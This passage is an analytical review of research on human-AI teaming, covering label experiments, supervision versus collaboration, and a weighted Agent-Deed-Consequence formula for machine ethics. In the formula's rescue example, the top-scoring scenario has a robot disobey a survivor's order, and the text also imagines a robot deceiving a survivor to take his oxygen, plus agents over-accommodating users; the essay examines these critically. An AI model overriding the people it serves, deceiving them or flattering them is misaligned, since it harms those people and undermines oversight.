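Another argument against treating AI systems as teammates is that people work harder for someone who will suffer with them if the work goes badly, and an AI system won't lose its job if the team fails. *No Bot BFF*, an Above and Beyond KM blog post about a conference talk by the researcher Jonathan Winter, attributes people's commitment to their human teammates to three things: everyone is vulnerable to the consequences of poor performance, a favor now is likely to bring one later, and people come to care about each other. According to the post, Winter and his colleagues found that mixed human-AI teams did worse than both all-human and all-AI teams.

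The talk appears to be based on more specific experiments. *Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Winter, 2025) describes an online study of 1,988 people and a laboratory study of 214 in Warsaw. The online participants solved arithmetic problems adapted from a US military aptitude test. Each had either a human or an AI counterpart throughout. In the first round, participants competed alone against this counterpart. In the second, the two competed as teammates against other teams. In the third, participants could hand their part in both contests over to the counterpart.

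This sequence helps separate commitment from other explanations. If people tried less hard whenever an AI was involved, their scores should also drop when they compete against one. If they distrusted the AI's arithmetic, they should be reluctant to delegate to it. As another check, each person in the laboratory study counted objects on a screen with a human teammate and with an AI teammate, and in each case the two members' outcomes were either independent or tied. If commitment is the cause, an AI teammate should reduce effort mainly when the outcomes are tied.

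Winter's description mentions lower performance in the competitive setting of the online study, but gives no figures for either experiment. It also doesn't list an all-AI condition, so the claim that mixed teams came last of three depends on the account of the talk. Free riding would also be hard to rule out, because a person who expects her AI partner to get nearly every sum right may try less hard, whatever she feels about her partner, since the team will do well anyway.

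Two other studies fit the commitment argument loosely. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) randomly placed automated co-workers in teams playing a Nintendo game, and the teams did worse even though the AI outperformed people at the game. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024) reports that teams with an AI member collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after it joined, and that 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates. But the gap in ingredients halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last. The AI had no more at stake by then, so people were probably learning to work around an unfamiliar partner. The comparison teams had kept their original members, so some of the early loss may be what any newcomer would have caused.

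In *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, pairs of people had miss rates about five percentage points lower than pairs of one person and one machine. Across the study, miss rates were lowest when partners collaborated, but collaborating rather than competing made no difference for the human-machine pairs. These results would be expected if people feel no particular loyalty to a machine on their side, but also if two people are better at dividing up a task.

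Even if the commitment argument is right, part of it still depends on what AI systems can do. An agent with a good memory could return favors, and people already grow fond of robot vacuum cleaners. According to the blog post, Winter himself suggested that more humanlike AI might narrow the gap. But no improvement in performance would make an AI system share the team's risks. And a company that made its system act hurt or grateful to get more effort from its staff would be doing what Robbins and colleagues object to. Oren Etzioni, who told Communications of the ACM that calling AI a "partner" is a mistake, thinks its lack of feelings simplifies matters because only its answers matter.

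### Experiments that change only the label

The easiest way to study whether the word "teammate" itself does any harm is to give everyone identical work and change only how it is described. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with managers in human resources and finance in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft. They first surveyed 1,261 of them, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, while 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. One executive at a logistics company described an agent with a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else".

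The managers then reviewed job descriptions or budget documents that contained planted errors. The experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists three descriptions of the drafts' source: an AI tool, a human employee the manager supervised, or "ALEX-3, an AI employee" the manager supervised. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents and that the researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

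Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues found effects only among managers whose organizations already had AI on their org charts. These managers caught 16% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts than when they thought an AI tool had. This was a drop of seven percentage points, which implies that they caught roughly 37% of errors instead of 44%. They also asked for extra review 44% more often, and assigned about nine percentage points less accountability to themselves and eight points more to the AI system.

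These effects are large enough to matter in an accounts department, but the evidence for them is weaker than the full sample size suggests. If 23% of the 813 reliable responses came from organizations with AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 187 people, or about 60 for each label. According to the registration, which does not mention charts, the researchers balanced the groups by field, how often managers reviewed others' work and how often they used AI. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they did not assign managers to employers, and firms with AI on their charts tended to be larger and have managers who were keener on AI. The label may have affected these managers because their organization had made it credible, as Wiles and colleagues favor, or because of some other trait of people who work at such firms.

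Public accounts of the study have been less careful. BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers helped run it, summarizes Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, as finding that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. The summary does not mention the subgroup. Fortune (2026) reported that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs. Managers whose firms have no AI on their organization charts would be wrong to conclude this about themselves.

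The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* found that managers checked work most carefully when they believed a person had done it. Wiles told HRD, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that people read a ChatGPT draft closely because their own name will be on it, but assume their organization would not have given them a bad AI employee. This may not fully explain the difference, since people presumably also assume their organization would not have hired a bad human one. Still, calling the AI an employee did not lead managers to check its work as carefully as they check a human employee's. Nor does the title make the AI answerable. One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a low performance review as a penalty, but that a mistake was still "on the technology".

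Smaller changes of wording have smaller and less consistent effects. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put people in the hospital. One version described the AI as an agent that "tried" to help and "made an error", while the other described it as an instrument of the company that built it. On a 100-point scale, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of about 50 with the agent wording and 49 with the instrument wording. Only students with little experience of AI blamed it more with the agent wording. In Petersen and Almor's statistical model, the agent wording reduced blame for the company, but the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies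 on it.

Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from such language. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Wiles and colleagues, where the affected managers worked in the places most familiar with AI. The two studies may be measuring different effects. A student who knows little about AI has only the story's wording to go on, while a manager with an agent on her team's org chart has been told by her employer what the agent is.

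*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants judged who was responsible for a harmful mistake with no clear culprit in an imagined bank-lending team. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they themselves were the human member. This need not contradict the finding that blame moves to the AI, because these studies compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, not two names for the same AI. A loan officer might well accept more blame when she works with an AI than with a human colleague, and still accept less if her bank calls the AI an employee than if it calls it software.

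### Whether the metaphor is harmless

Defenders of the word "teammate" can point out that it has been useful to engineers. Klein and colleagues got their ten challenges by studying human teams, and a designer who thought only about tools might never ask whether the Surfside robot should tell the shoring crew about a narrow gap. Shneiderman concedes part of this. He says users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, and suggests putting proven features of teammate designs into devices that people control.

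The word "teammate" might also make people more willing to work with AI. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) compared more and less humanlike presentations of an AI system in six studies with 1,128 participants. The more humanlike presentations raised people's stated willingness to collaborate by 0.36 to 0.68 standard deviations in four of the studies, but did not raise it in the other two. Participants only imagined the collaboration, though, and willingness is not always an advantage. The managers in the affected subgroup were generally enthusiastic about AI.

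The survey by Wiles and colleagues suggests that firms can get managers' enthusiasm for AI without describing it as an employee. Managers whose leaders described AI in employee-like terms were more optimistic and more eager to adopt it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the firm would use it. Managers whose leaders described AI as a tool were also keen to adopt it and did not show the same insecurity. These are correlations, and a firm's reasons for choosing its language may also affect morale.

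On this evidence, calling an AI system a teammate in conversation probably does little harm, since the label alone did not measurably change how the average manager checked its work. Giving it a job title and a place on the organizational chart is riskier. An organization that does so can follow Wiles and colleagues' advice to name a person responsible for each agent's work.

Shneiderman's main objection is that the teammate metaphor leads designers to build the wrong system, and none of these experiments tests it. They keep the system the same and change what users are told about it. To test the objection, researchers would need to give several design teams the same problem, ask half of them to build a teammate and half to build a tool, and then compare how well people worked with the resulting systems.

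## The case that teaming is achievable

Several defenders of human-AI teaming agree with skeptics that an AI system cannot take responsibility for its mistakes and doesn't think as a person does. They argue that it can still belong to a team, because people readily treat machines as partners and engineers can build machines with the skills a partner needs. Some add that the usual alternative, in which a person watches the machine and steps in when it fails, works badly.

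### How readily people team up with machines

In the classic experiment, reported in *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) gave 56 college students a puzzle about surviving in a desert. Each student ranked 12 items, including a flashlight, a mirror and a quart of water, by importance, then exchanged views about each item with a computer and ranked them again.

Psychologists already knew of two ways to make people feel part of a team, and the experiment combined them. To create a shared identity, the experimenters told half the students they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer". The others were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". To create interdependence, the experimenters told half the students they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and told the rest that only their own work would count. The computer gave every student the same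 comments. It also produced its ranking by reordering the student's ranking according to a fixed rule, so an item the student had put second, for example, would come fifth.

Students who expected to share an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team. They considered themselves more similar to the computer and more cooperative, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its rankings. The team color made no detectable difference. Across seven measures, the F statistic, which compares differences between groups with variation within them and tends to be around 1 when a treatment has no effect, ranged from 4.9 to 27.9 for the shared evaluation and stayed below 1 for the team color.

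The shared evaluation probably worked because it gave students a stake in how well the computer did. In an earlier study of human groups, people also conformed more to the group when a cash prize depended on everyone's performance. It is harder to explain why the shared identity failed, since other researchers had influenced people with little more than a badge and a sign on a door. Nass and colleagues suggest that a team label works only when it leads people to feel interdependent. On this account, the team color had no effect because the experiment had already told every student whether the outcomes were tied. They did not test this explanation, and with only about 28 students for each label, they could have missed a small effect. Almost 30 years later, Wiles and colleagues similarly found that calling an AI system an employee made no measurable difference to the average manager.

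Nass and colleagues conclude that being on a team with a computer has the same effects as being on a team with a person. But none of their students had a human partner, so the comparison relies on earlier studies.

The result is also less encouraging than it first appears. Students who expected a shared evaluation thought more highly of information that was identical for everyone, and they gave more weight to a ranking the computer derived mechanically from their own. Designers can apparently get people to treat a machine as a teammate without improving the machine. Nass himself did not think this made machines good teammates. He and Groom argued in 2007 that robots lacked what a teammate needs.

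### Teamwork as a skill that engineers can build

Even if people are willing to work with machines, the machines have to be good partners. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that AI systems need "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. They compare this to playing a duet. The notes may be the same as in a solo, but each musician also has to know where the parts depend on each other, be able to follow and cue the other player, and judge when to do so.

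Some interdependence is unavoidable, as when one partner cannot start until the other has finished, and some is optional, such as warning a partner about something unexpected. A machine that can only do its own job cannot offer this optional help, which is often the most useful thing a good colleague does.

Johnson and Vera ask for three properties, which are observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that others can see a member's status and what it knows about the task. The other two are also among the four requirements of Klein and colleagues, whose work Johnson and Vera cite. They want each property to work in both directions, so a machine should also be able to observe its partners, anticipate them and influence them, if only by a suggestion or a warning. Their list leaves out agreeing to take part, the central idea of the Basic Compact, and includes only properties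 that an engineer can specify and test.

Their best example is planning software that NASA's Ames Research Center supplied in 2002 for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Mission engineers entered 500 to 700 activities and a similar number of constraints, then pressed a button marked "Plan All". The software returned the plan that fitted in the most science, but it had moved everything around, so the engineers found the plan very hard to check or change. They began calling the software "the blender", and the mission nearly dropped it before the rovers landed.

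The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Designers who watched them work decided that pinning would solve the wrong problem, because the engineers wanted the software to respect the arrangement they had already made. The designers and AI researchers then developed an algorithm that changed this arrangement as little as possible while still optimizing the whole plan. The engineers could now produce plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA later used the software for two more Mars missions and the International Space Station.

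Vera led the development of software for these missions, so this is an insider's account. Still, it shows that changing the underlying algorithm, and not only the interface, can make a system much easier to work with. It doesn't show that the designers needed to think of the software as a teammate, because Shneiderman could describe the same change as giving engineers more control over a powerful tool.

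Johnson and Vera's main cautionary example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, whose designers expected automation to do most of the sailing. The ship needed about 55 sailors, a third of a frigate's crew. But their training took 18 months instead of six, only experienced sailors could serve, and the ship achieved about a third as many of its mission goals as a frigate. Johnson and Vera think the automation performed as promised but the designers failed to treat the crew as part of the system. However, they admit they have no data on how much effort went into teaming, and a crew a third the size might achieve a third as much simply because it is smaller.

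They also claim that projects aiming at full automation end up needing collaboration with people, but one of their examples is out of date. In 2019 they contrasted Tesla's driver-assistance system, which was already on sale, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were not yet a commercial product. Waymo has since opened a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. Some jobs evidently don't need a human partner at the controls, and the case for teaming is stronger where a person still has something to contribute.

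Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, also break teamwork into skills that engineers can work on. They choose communication, coordination and adaptation because every team needs these for any task, and they doubt that a machine needs all of a person's social and emotional abilities. The main gap they identify in coordination is the implicit kind, where members act on what they expect each other to do without discussing it. To close it, they suggest giving the machine a model of what its teammates know, want and are likely to do next.

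Language models have made some of this easier. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe agents that plan several steps ahead, explain themselves, sustain long exchanges and revise their own work. They think many organizations waste these abilities by treating agents as static tools. But they warn that an agent can be too accommodating and give people false confidence. In Johnson and Vera's terms, such an agent is easy to direct but hard to observe, because its partner cannot tell whether it agrees with her plan or is only accommodating her.

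### Supervision and the loss of awareness

Teaming with AI could be difficult and still be better than supervising it. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue this in *Human control of AI systems*, mainly with examples from defense and security. They divide a supervisor's work into planning the task, programming the machine, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result.

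The trouble usually begins with monitoring. A supervisor needs situational awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next, and this is hard to maintain while watching a machine that usually works. Her skills deteriorate from disuse, she becomes less sensitive to important signals, and she grows complacent. When the machine fails, she may notice too late or not know what to do. Her employer may then decide that people cannot intervene quickly enough and automate more of the job, which leaves her with less to do before the next failure. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem the "ironies of automation" because a more capable machine can leave its operator with a harder job.

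Tsamados and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot air-defense missile system, which has a history of attacking friendly forces and detecting targets that did not exist. After an investigation, the Army admitted that training standards were missing, that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and that operators "commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks". Tsamados and colleagues also cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. By their account, the crew could not work out what caused the failure or how to resolve it.

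Neither example shows that supervision is bound to fail. The Army's findings suggest some obvious fixes, starting with setting the missing training standards. Both systems are also much older than foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind current chatbots and agents. Tsamados and colleagues are mainly concerned with these newer models.

They think foundation models make a supervisor's job harder. These models process information faster and on a larger scale than anyone can check, and they cannot reliably report what they are unable to do. The models may also respond differently to the same request, so the operator has no clear baseline for spotting faults. Research on older automation suggests that people feel less in control as machines take over more of the work, and that this can weaken their sense of responsibility for the outcome.

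At the same time, these models need more human involvement than an autopilot, because someone has to write the request, check the answer and try again if it is wrong. The analyst working with an AI system on the flood-defense report is therefore already taking part in the work. If she only supervised, she would wait for a draft and correct its mistakes, which Tsamados and colleagues call negative control. They prefer positive control, in which she contributes throughout, perhaps by questioning a source before the system builds a chapter on it. In their view, the person and the system produce control together, through "collaborative agency".

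They set out four requirements for control of this kind. The members need a shared picture of the task and of each other's abilities, and good channels for reporting problems and changes. Members must be able to commit to a course of action, so that a departure from it stands out as a possible malfunction. They also need conventions, which develop as they work together repeatedly.

Tsamados and colleagues concede that teaming faces several obstacles. Researchers have tested human-machine teams mostly in short laboratory simulations, and realistic experiments with foundation models are expensive. Research on teaming has focused on performance and lacks clear measures of whether a team behaves legally and ethically. Some tasks may allow so little risk that nobody should use an unpredictable AI system for them, even under human control. They also say that supervision could become the best approach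 again if developers moved to AI systems that were easier to explain and predict.

A more serious difficulty is that the properties that make a system hard to supervise also make it hard to work with as a teammate. If the analyst cannot predict a system well enough to supervise it, she will struggle to form a shared picture of the work with it. Tsamados and colleagues admit that this is probably the hardest of their requirements for foundation models to meet. Their complaint that the models cannot reason or plan has become outdated since 2024, but their complaint about predictability still holds. Their argument gives good reasons to keep people active in the work, but it does not show that an active person will keep control of a system she doesn't understand.

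Tsamados and colleagues accept that some decisions need a morally accountable party and that an AI system cannot fill that role, so a person who shares agency with the system does not share blame with it. Under their proposal, the person is therefore fully answerable for results she only partly controls, unless her organization limits what it holds her responsible for.

### Dogs, sidekicks and toddlers

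Many of the skeptics' requirements for team membership are based on teams of competent adults. Defenders of teaming reply that people already work closely with partners who are neither humanlike nor their equals.

Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who work with opaque AI systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A soldier cannot see into a dog's mind, and the dog may disobey, but soldiers still trust these dogs in dangerous situations. Wood thinks this trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A pet's owner may know much less about animal behavior than an animal psychologist, but may trust the pet more and be better at sensing when something is wrong. Wood adds in a footnote that familiarity alone may not make an animal's behavior predictable, and that some technical knowledge is also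 necessary.

A handler would work with the system from its training onwards. She would learn what data it was trained on, watch its mistakes and try to trick it, so she had seen it fail before she relied on it. In the field, she would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it. Afterwards, she would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. She would also be responsible for the outcome, as a dog's handler is responsible for deciding to take off the muzzle.

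Wood acknowledges limits to the analogy with dogs. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog makes a mistake in one place. A dog can also be sincere, but it is unclear whether an AI system could be. Soldiers' attachment to robots is another problem, because an army buys robots partly so that it can lose them instead of people. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot.

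Familiarity also requires a partner that stays much the same. Tsamados and colleagues note that providers regularly update foundation models, so a handler who has spent a year learning how a system behaves may find that some of its behavior has changed. An army that trains its own system can control when it changes, but an office worker using a company's chatbot usually cannot.

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), who build AI systems for the military, found the debate over whether AI is a tool or a teammate "quite sterile" for that work. In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, they suggest designing AI as a sidekick like Batman's butler Alfred, who does some of the work, makes the rest easier, and anticipates what the hero needs without getting in the way. Their six design principles for engineers are to automate work that doesn't need human thought, fit the user's workflow, earn trust,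 learn from feedback, prefer simplicity to cleverness, and show each user only the information that suits her and her task.

Bruni and colleagues applied these principles to three prototypes. One finds and summarizes documents for Army intelligence analysts, another gives instructions to Navy aircraft mechanics through augmented-reality glasses, and the third helps missile-defense analysts explore simulation data. Bruni and colleagues report no test of whether people worked better with any of the prototypes. They also have a commercial interest, since "Sidekick" is a trademark of Aptima, which employs two of the three researchers.

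Discretion may also not be a good quality in a teammate. The automation that silently corrected for ice on a wing stayed out of the pilots' way until they were in trouble. Bruni and colleagues also want a sidekick to be open about its limits, but a designer who wants it to be both discreet and open still has to decide when it should interrupt.

The conditions that Bratman and others set for acting together are so demanding that young children and animals often fail to meet them (Strasser, 2024). Macer, the toddler who opened the closet for his father, probably had no intention that referred to his father's intention, let alone common knowledge of both intentions. But it would be odd to deny that they did something together. Philosophers have described such unequal partnerships as asymmetric joint actions, in which the partners contribute different abilities and one may meet much lower conditions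 than the other.

*From tools to social agents* extends this idea to machines. It argues that different kinds of being may realize social abilities in different ways, and it looks for the minimum an artificial agent would need to act and coordinate with a person. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They suggest that some interactions with current or future AI may fall between mere tool use and proper social interaction. A skeptic could accept this modest claim without agreeing that the machine is a full partner.

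### An answer to the skeptics, or a new definition of "teammate"?

These proposals lower the standard for being a teammate, but the lower standard wasn't invented to suit AI. The National Academies committee counts a search dog as part of a rescue team, and Klein and colleagues allowed that a machine might one day join a team as a novice does. The examples of the dog and the toddler are a good answer to anyone who says a teammate must have a humanlike mind or equal status.

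Asymmetric accounts are a weaker answer to Gilbert. They reduce how much an agent must understand to act with someone, but they do not give it moral standing. A toddler, and perhaps a dog, can be wronged, so each can be owed something even if it owes little in return, whereas the analyst owes her AI system nothing. A defender of teaming therefore still has to side with Bratman about obligation.

Wood avoids this problem by saying that it doesn't matter whether AI systems are truly agents, as long as their handlers view them as collaborators. This turns the claim that AI can be a teammate into a recommendation about how to think of AI, and Shneiderman recommends the opposite. Wood expects the idea of a handler to make people more watchful, since nobody assumes that a dog will always behave. But the managers whose companies listed AI on their organizational charts became less watchful when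 they thought an AI employee had written a draft. Comparing AI to a dog may well encourage a different attitude than calling it an employee, but Wood offers no experiment showing that his analogy makes people more watchful.

The sidekick is closer still to Shneiderman's position. Its users stay in control and can switch off its help whenever they like, so he could call it a supertool without changing its design. Calling it a teammate adds to that description only if it can also influence what people do, as Johnson and Vera's two-way directability requires. A search dog meets this condition when it alerts at a pile of rubble and the crew starts digging there. A machine can do the same without a humanlike mind or any obligations. But the crew needs good reason to act on its reports, and the students in Nass and colleagues' study showed that people may act on a machine's advice without good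 reason.

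## The case for including people in a machine's ethical decisions

When a search dog finds a survivor, its handler and the crew decide whether she is worth the hours it will take to dig her out. A robot working deep in the rubble, out of radio contact, may have to decide alone. Some researchers accept that AI systems are poor judges of such questions, and propose to compensate by including people in the machine's ethical decisions.

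### Ethics inside the machine

Embedded AI ethics is the problem of building ethical judgment into a system that will face ethical choices in use. It differs from "embedded ethics", which means placing ethicists in the teams that develop a technology. An ethicist on a development team might persuade the engineers not to give a rescue robot a saw. If the robot does have a saw, embedded AI ethics concerns how it should decide whether to amputate a trapped man's leg. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, planned for both in its In the Moment program, in which companies develop software to make difficult decisions while experts on ethics and law advise throughout the research.

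Engineers who want to build ethics into a machine must first choose which ethical tradition to use. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) compares three. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, deontologists by whether it follows moral rules, and virtue ethicists by the character of whoever performs it. These traditions can conflict even in an ordinary hospital. In an example from NC State's *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*, a care robot has two patients, one unconscious and in urgent need, the other less ill but demanding to go first. Treating the unconscious patient first would probably lead to a better result, but a rule against treating people without their consent, taken literally, would forbid the robot to touch her.

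### A formula with adjustable weights

In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022) assume that machines cannot yet compute moral principles or the theories behind them. They propose that the AI rate its options and a person decide how much each kind of rating counts. The ratings follow the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which co-author Veljko Dubljević had earlier developed with others to explain how people make quick moral judgments. It holds that people separately evaluate the character and intentions of the person acting, the act itself and its results, and then combine these evaluations. The three components correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

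Pflanzer and colleagues turn the model into a weighted average:

M = A·W_A + D·W_D + C·W_C

A, D and C are the AI's ratings of an option's agent, deed and consequences, each from 1 to 5. The programmer or user sets the three weights, which sum to 1, so the option's moral value, M, also falls between 1 and 5. The AI should prefer the option with the highest M. The formula can only evaluate options, so the AI needs another way to come up with them.

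Their main example resembles the collapse at Surfside. A rescue robot finds a conscious man whose leg is pinned under debris and, near him, an unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. Two more survivors lie deeper in the building, which may come down at any moment, but the robot cannot know they are there. Pflanzer and colleagues imagine three ways the rescue could go and score each with two sets of weights.

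| Scenario | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot amputates without consent and takes both people out. The other two are lost. | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 2. It amputates with consent and proposes a further search, but obeys the man's order to leave. The other two are lost. | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 3. It amputates with consent, disobeys the order to leave and searches further. All four survive. | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

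Scenario 3 scores 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4 under the first set of weights. Pflanzer and colleagues conclude that an AI able to compare all three scenarios would rate searching further as the most ethical choice.

The accepted manuscript's abstract says that a human "must remain 'in the loop' to arbitrate ethical considerations". The published abstract, which NC State reproduces, leaves this clause out, though both versions still have a human moral agent moderate the weights. The omission makes the abstract more accurate, because a human in the loop approves, corrects or weighs a decision before it takes effect, while someone who sets three numbers in an office may never see the decision.

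### What the weights decide

Both sets of weights rank the scenarios in the same order, and most other weights would too. The score for scenario 2 minus the score for scenario 3 is W_A − 2W_C, so obeying the man (scenario 2) beats searching further (scenario 3) only if character has more than twice the weight of consequences. This is impossible if consequences have at least a third of the total weight. Scenario 1 can never rank first alone, because it does not beat scenario 2 on any component.

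The weight on deeds doesn't affect the order of the three scenarios, because all three deeds get a 4. The 4 for scenario 1 is odd, because the robot cuts off a man's leg without asking him. Pflanzer and colleagues explain that the robot still used the most efficient way of possibly saving both people. If a user who cared most about consent put all the weight on deeds, the formula would rate the three scenarios as equally good.

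The ratings therefore matter at least as much as the weights. Suppose the AI treated disobeying a direct order as a fault in the deed and rated the deed in scenario 3 a 2 instead of a 4. The scenario's score with the first set of weights would fall from 4.4 to 3.8, just below the 3.9 for obeying. Pflanzer and colleagues call their ratings arbitrary and provide no scale, so it would be unfair to read much into any one of them. But choosing between a 2 and a 4 for disobedience is a moral judgment, and they leave it to the AI, which is supposed to apply definitions and examples from moral theories that they themselves assume machines cannot compute. A language model can now produce such ratings from a written description, which makes the plan more practical than it was in 2022 but doesn't show that the ratings are right, or that they would stay the same if someone described the rescue in different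 words.

It is also unclear whose character the AI should rate. In the example, it rates the robot's. But elsewhere the manuscript's example of a judgment about agents is whether one person is more worth saving than another, and in the published version it is whether one person is more virtuous. If the AI rated people's character, the robot would be ranking survivors by their virtue rather than checking its own conduct.

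Averaging also lets good results outweigh almost anything. If the robot deceived a survivor and took his oxygen by force, and by doing so saved several other people, it might earn the lowest ratings for character and deed and the highest for consequences (1, 1 and 5). It would then score 3.4 with the second set of weights, the same as scenario 1. According to Pflanzer and colleagues' own summary of the ADC model, people judge a case negatively if some or all of its components are negative, so the formula contradicts the summary.

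The original psychology is more permissive. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) predict a negative judgment when all three components are negative, but allow that mixed cases can be judged positively. For instance, people may accept a lie if a good person tells it and it has good consequences. This is closer to how the formula works, but two of the three components are good in each of their examples of an acceptable mixed case, while only one is good in the forcible theft of oxygen.

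Experiments by Dubljević and colleagues also raise a problem for fixed weights. People read about a man who might have syphilis and either lied to his wife about it or told her the truth, or about a martial arts instructor who either calmed or crippled a hijacker. The researchers varied the man's character, his act and the outcome independently. All three affected how acceptable people found the case, but they also interacted, and their strength differed in the high-stakes hijacking. In a weighted average with fixed weights, a good intention adds the same amount whatever the deed, and the same weights apply to a minor lie and a hijacking. Even a formula that fitted these judgments perfectly would only predict what people find acceptable, and people can accept things that are wrong.

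One remedy is to make some rules absolute instead of averaging them with other considerations. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five kinds of simulated rescue agent, three of which had to follow a rule against entering hazardous areas. Those three never broke the rule in any experiment, while the other two did enter hazardous areas. Following the rule did not necessarily reduce success. When crossing a hazard carried a penalty, an agent that followed the rule completed 81% of its assigned rescues, against 73% for an agent designed only to complete its assignment. Another agent, called Dutiful, also stopped to save other victims, but only if it could still finish its assigned rescue. In the collapsed building, a robot like this would search further only if it predicted that it could still get the first two people out. The rules would be difficult to write, since valid consent from a man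 in severe pain is much harder to define than a hazardous square on a map.

### Deciding before the outcome is known

Scenario 3 gets its 5 for consequences because the search succeeded, but the robot could not have known that it would, or even that anyone was left to find. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest either rating the consequences afterwards, which can evaluate what the AI did but comes too late to help the robot choose, or predicting them beforehand with an acceptable degree of error.

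The choice of weights also matters more when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a failed search, in which the building falls on everyone, gets a 1 for consequences and all the other ratings stay the same. With the first set of weights, searching further then scores higher than obeying only if the robot thinks the search has at least a 69% chance of success. With the second set, the threshold drops to about 58%. A robot that estimated the chance at 65% would obey the man under the first set and overrule him under the second, so the person who chose the weights would have affected the decision, though the estimate would still come from the robot.

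The person who set the robot's weights may have finished her part months before the building fell. The only human involved while the robot decides is the man under the debris. He consents to losing his leg and orders the robot to take him out, but in the highest-scoring scenario it disobeys him. The person who set the weights is hardly a member of the robot's team by the usual test of interdependence. Pflanzer and colleagues concede that providing ethical oversight to an algorithm may be a novel definition of human-AI teaming.

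They have a good reply about timing, since many life-or-death situations leave no time for meaningful human input, and setting priorities beforehand may be the only way for a person to take part. They also want whoever chooses the weights to be accountable for justifying them, which partly answers Shneiderman's concern about responsibility. The person could reasonably defend choosing to care more about outcomes than about obedience, but it would be harsh to make her answer for a rating that the AI produced on the spot.

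Pflanzer and colleagues also reply that adjustable weights avoid a long philosophical debate over which ethical theory an AI should follow, because the same formula can suit several. A consequentialist can put all the weight on consequences. But a deontologist who thinks some acts are forbidden whatever the results cannot express that by giving deeds a somewhat larger weight. Whoever picks the weights also takes a side in the debate, even if only for one robot. Pflanzer and colleagues regard the arrangement as temporary, to be used until AI systems have shown they can handle such situations by themselves.

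### Later work on the ADC model

Dubljević and other colleagues have since tested the model on driving. *Morality on the road* asked professional philosophers to judge traffic cases that varied whether a parent was caring or abusive, whether she obeyed the rules of the road, and whether the child got to school on time. All three factors again influenced their judgments. This supports the model as an account of how people make moral judgments, but the cases did not involve automated vehicles.

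Shussett and Dubljević then restated the model in deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. NC State's *How to Make 'Smart City' Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) illustrates their approach with an AI that controls traffic lights. The AI should turn the signal green for an approaching ambulance with its lights flashing, but not for an ordinary driver who has put flashing lights on his car to get home faster. The two requests look alike but differ in who is making them and why, so a rule about legitimate requests handles them better than an average would. The AI must still tell an ambulance from an impostor, which deontic logic does not help it do.

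In October 2025, the restated model was still a proposal. Shussett said the next step was to test it in simulations, and then in the real world if it behaved consistently. Dubljević also told NC State that people can learn what they should do from an explanation, whereas computers need a mathematical formula. Language models cast doubt on the claim about computers, because developers can now change a model's decisions by describing a moral priority in a sentence.

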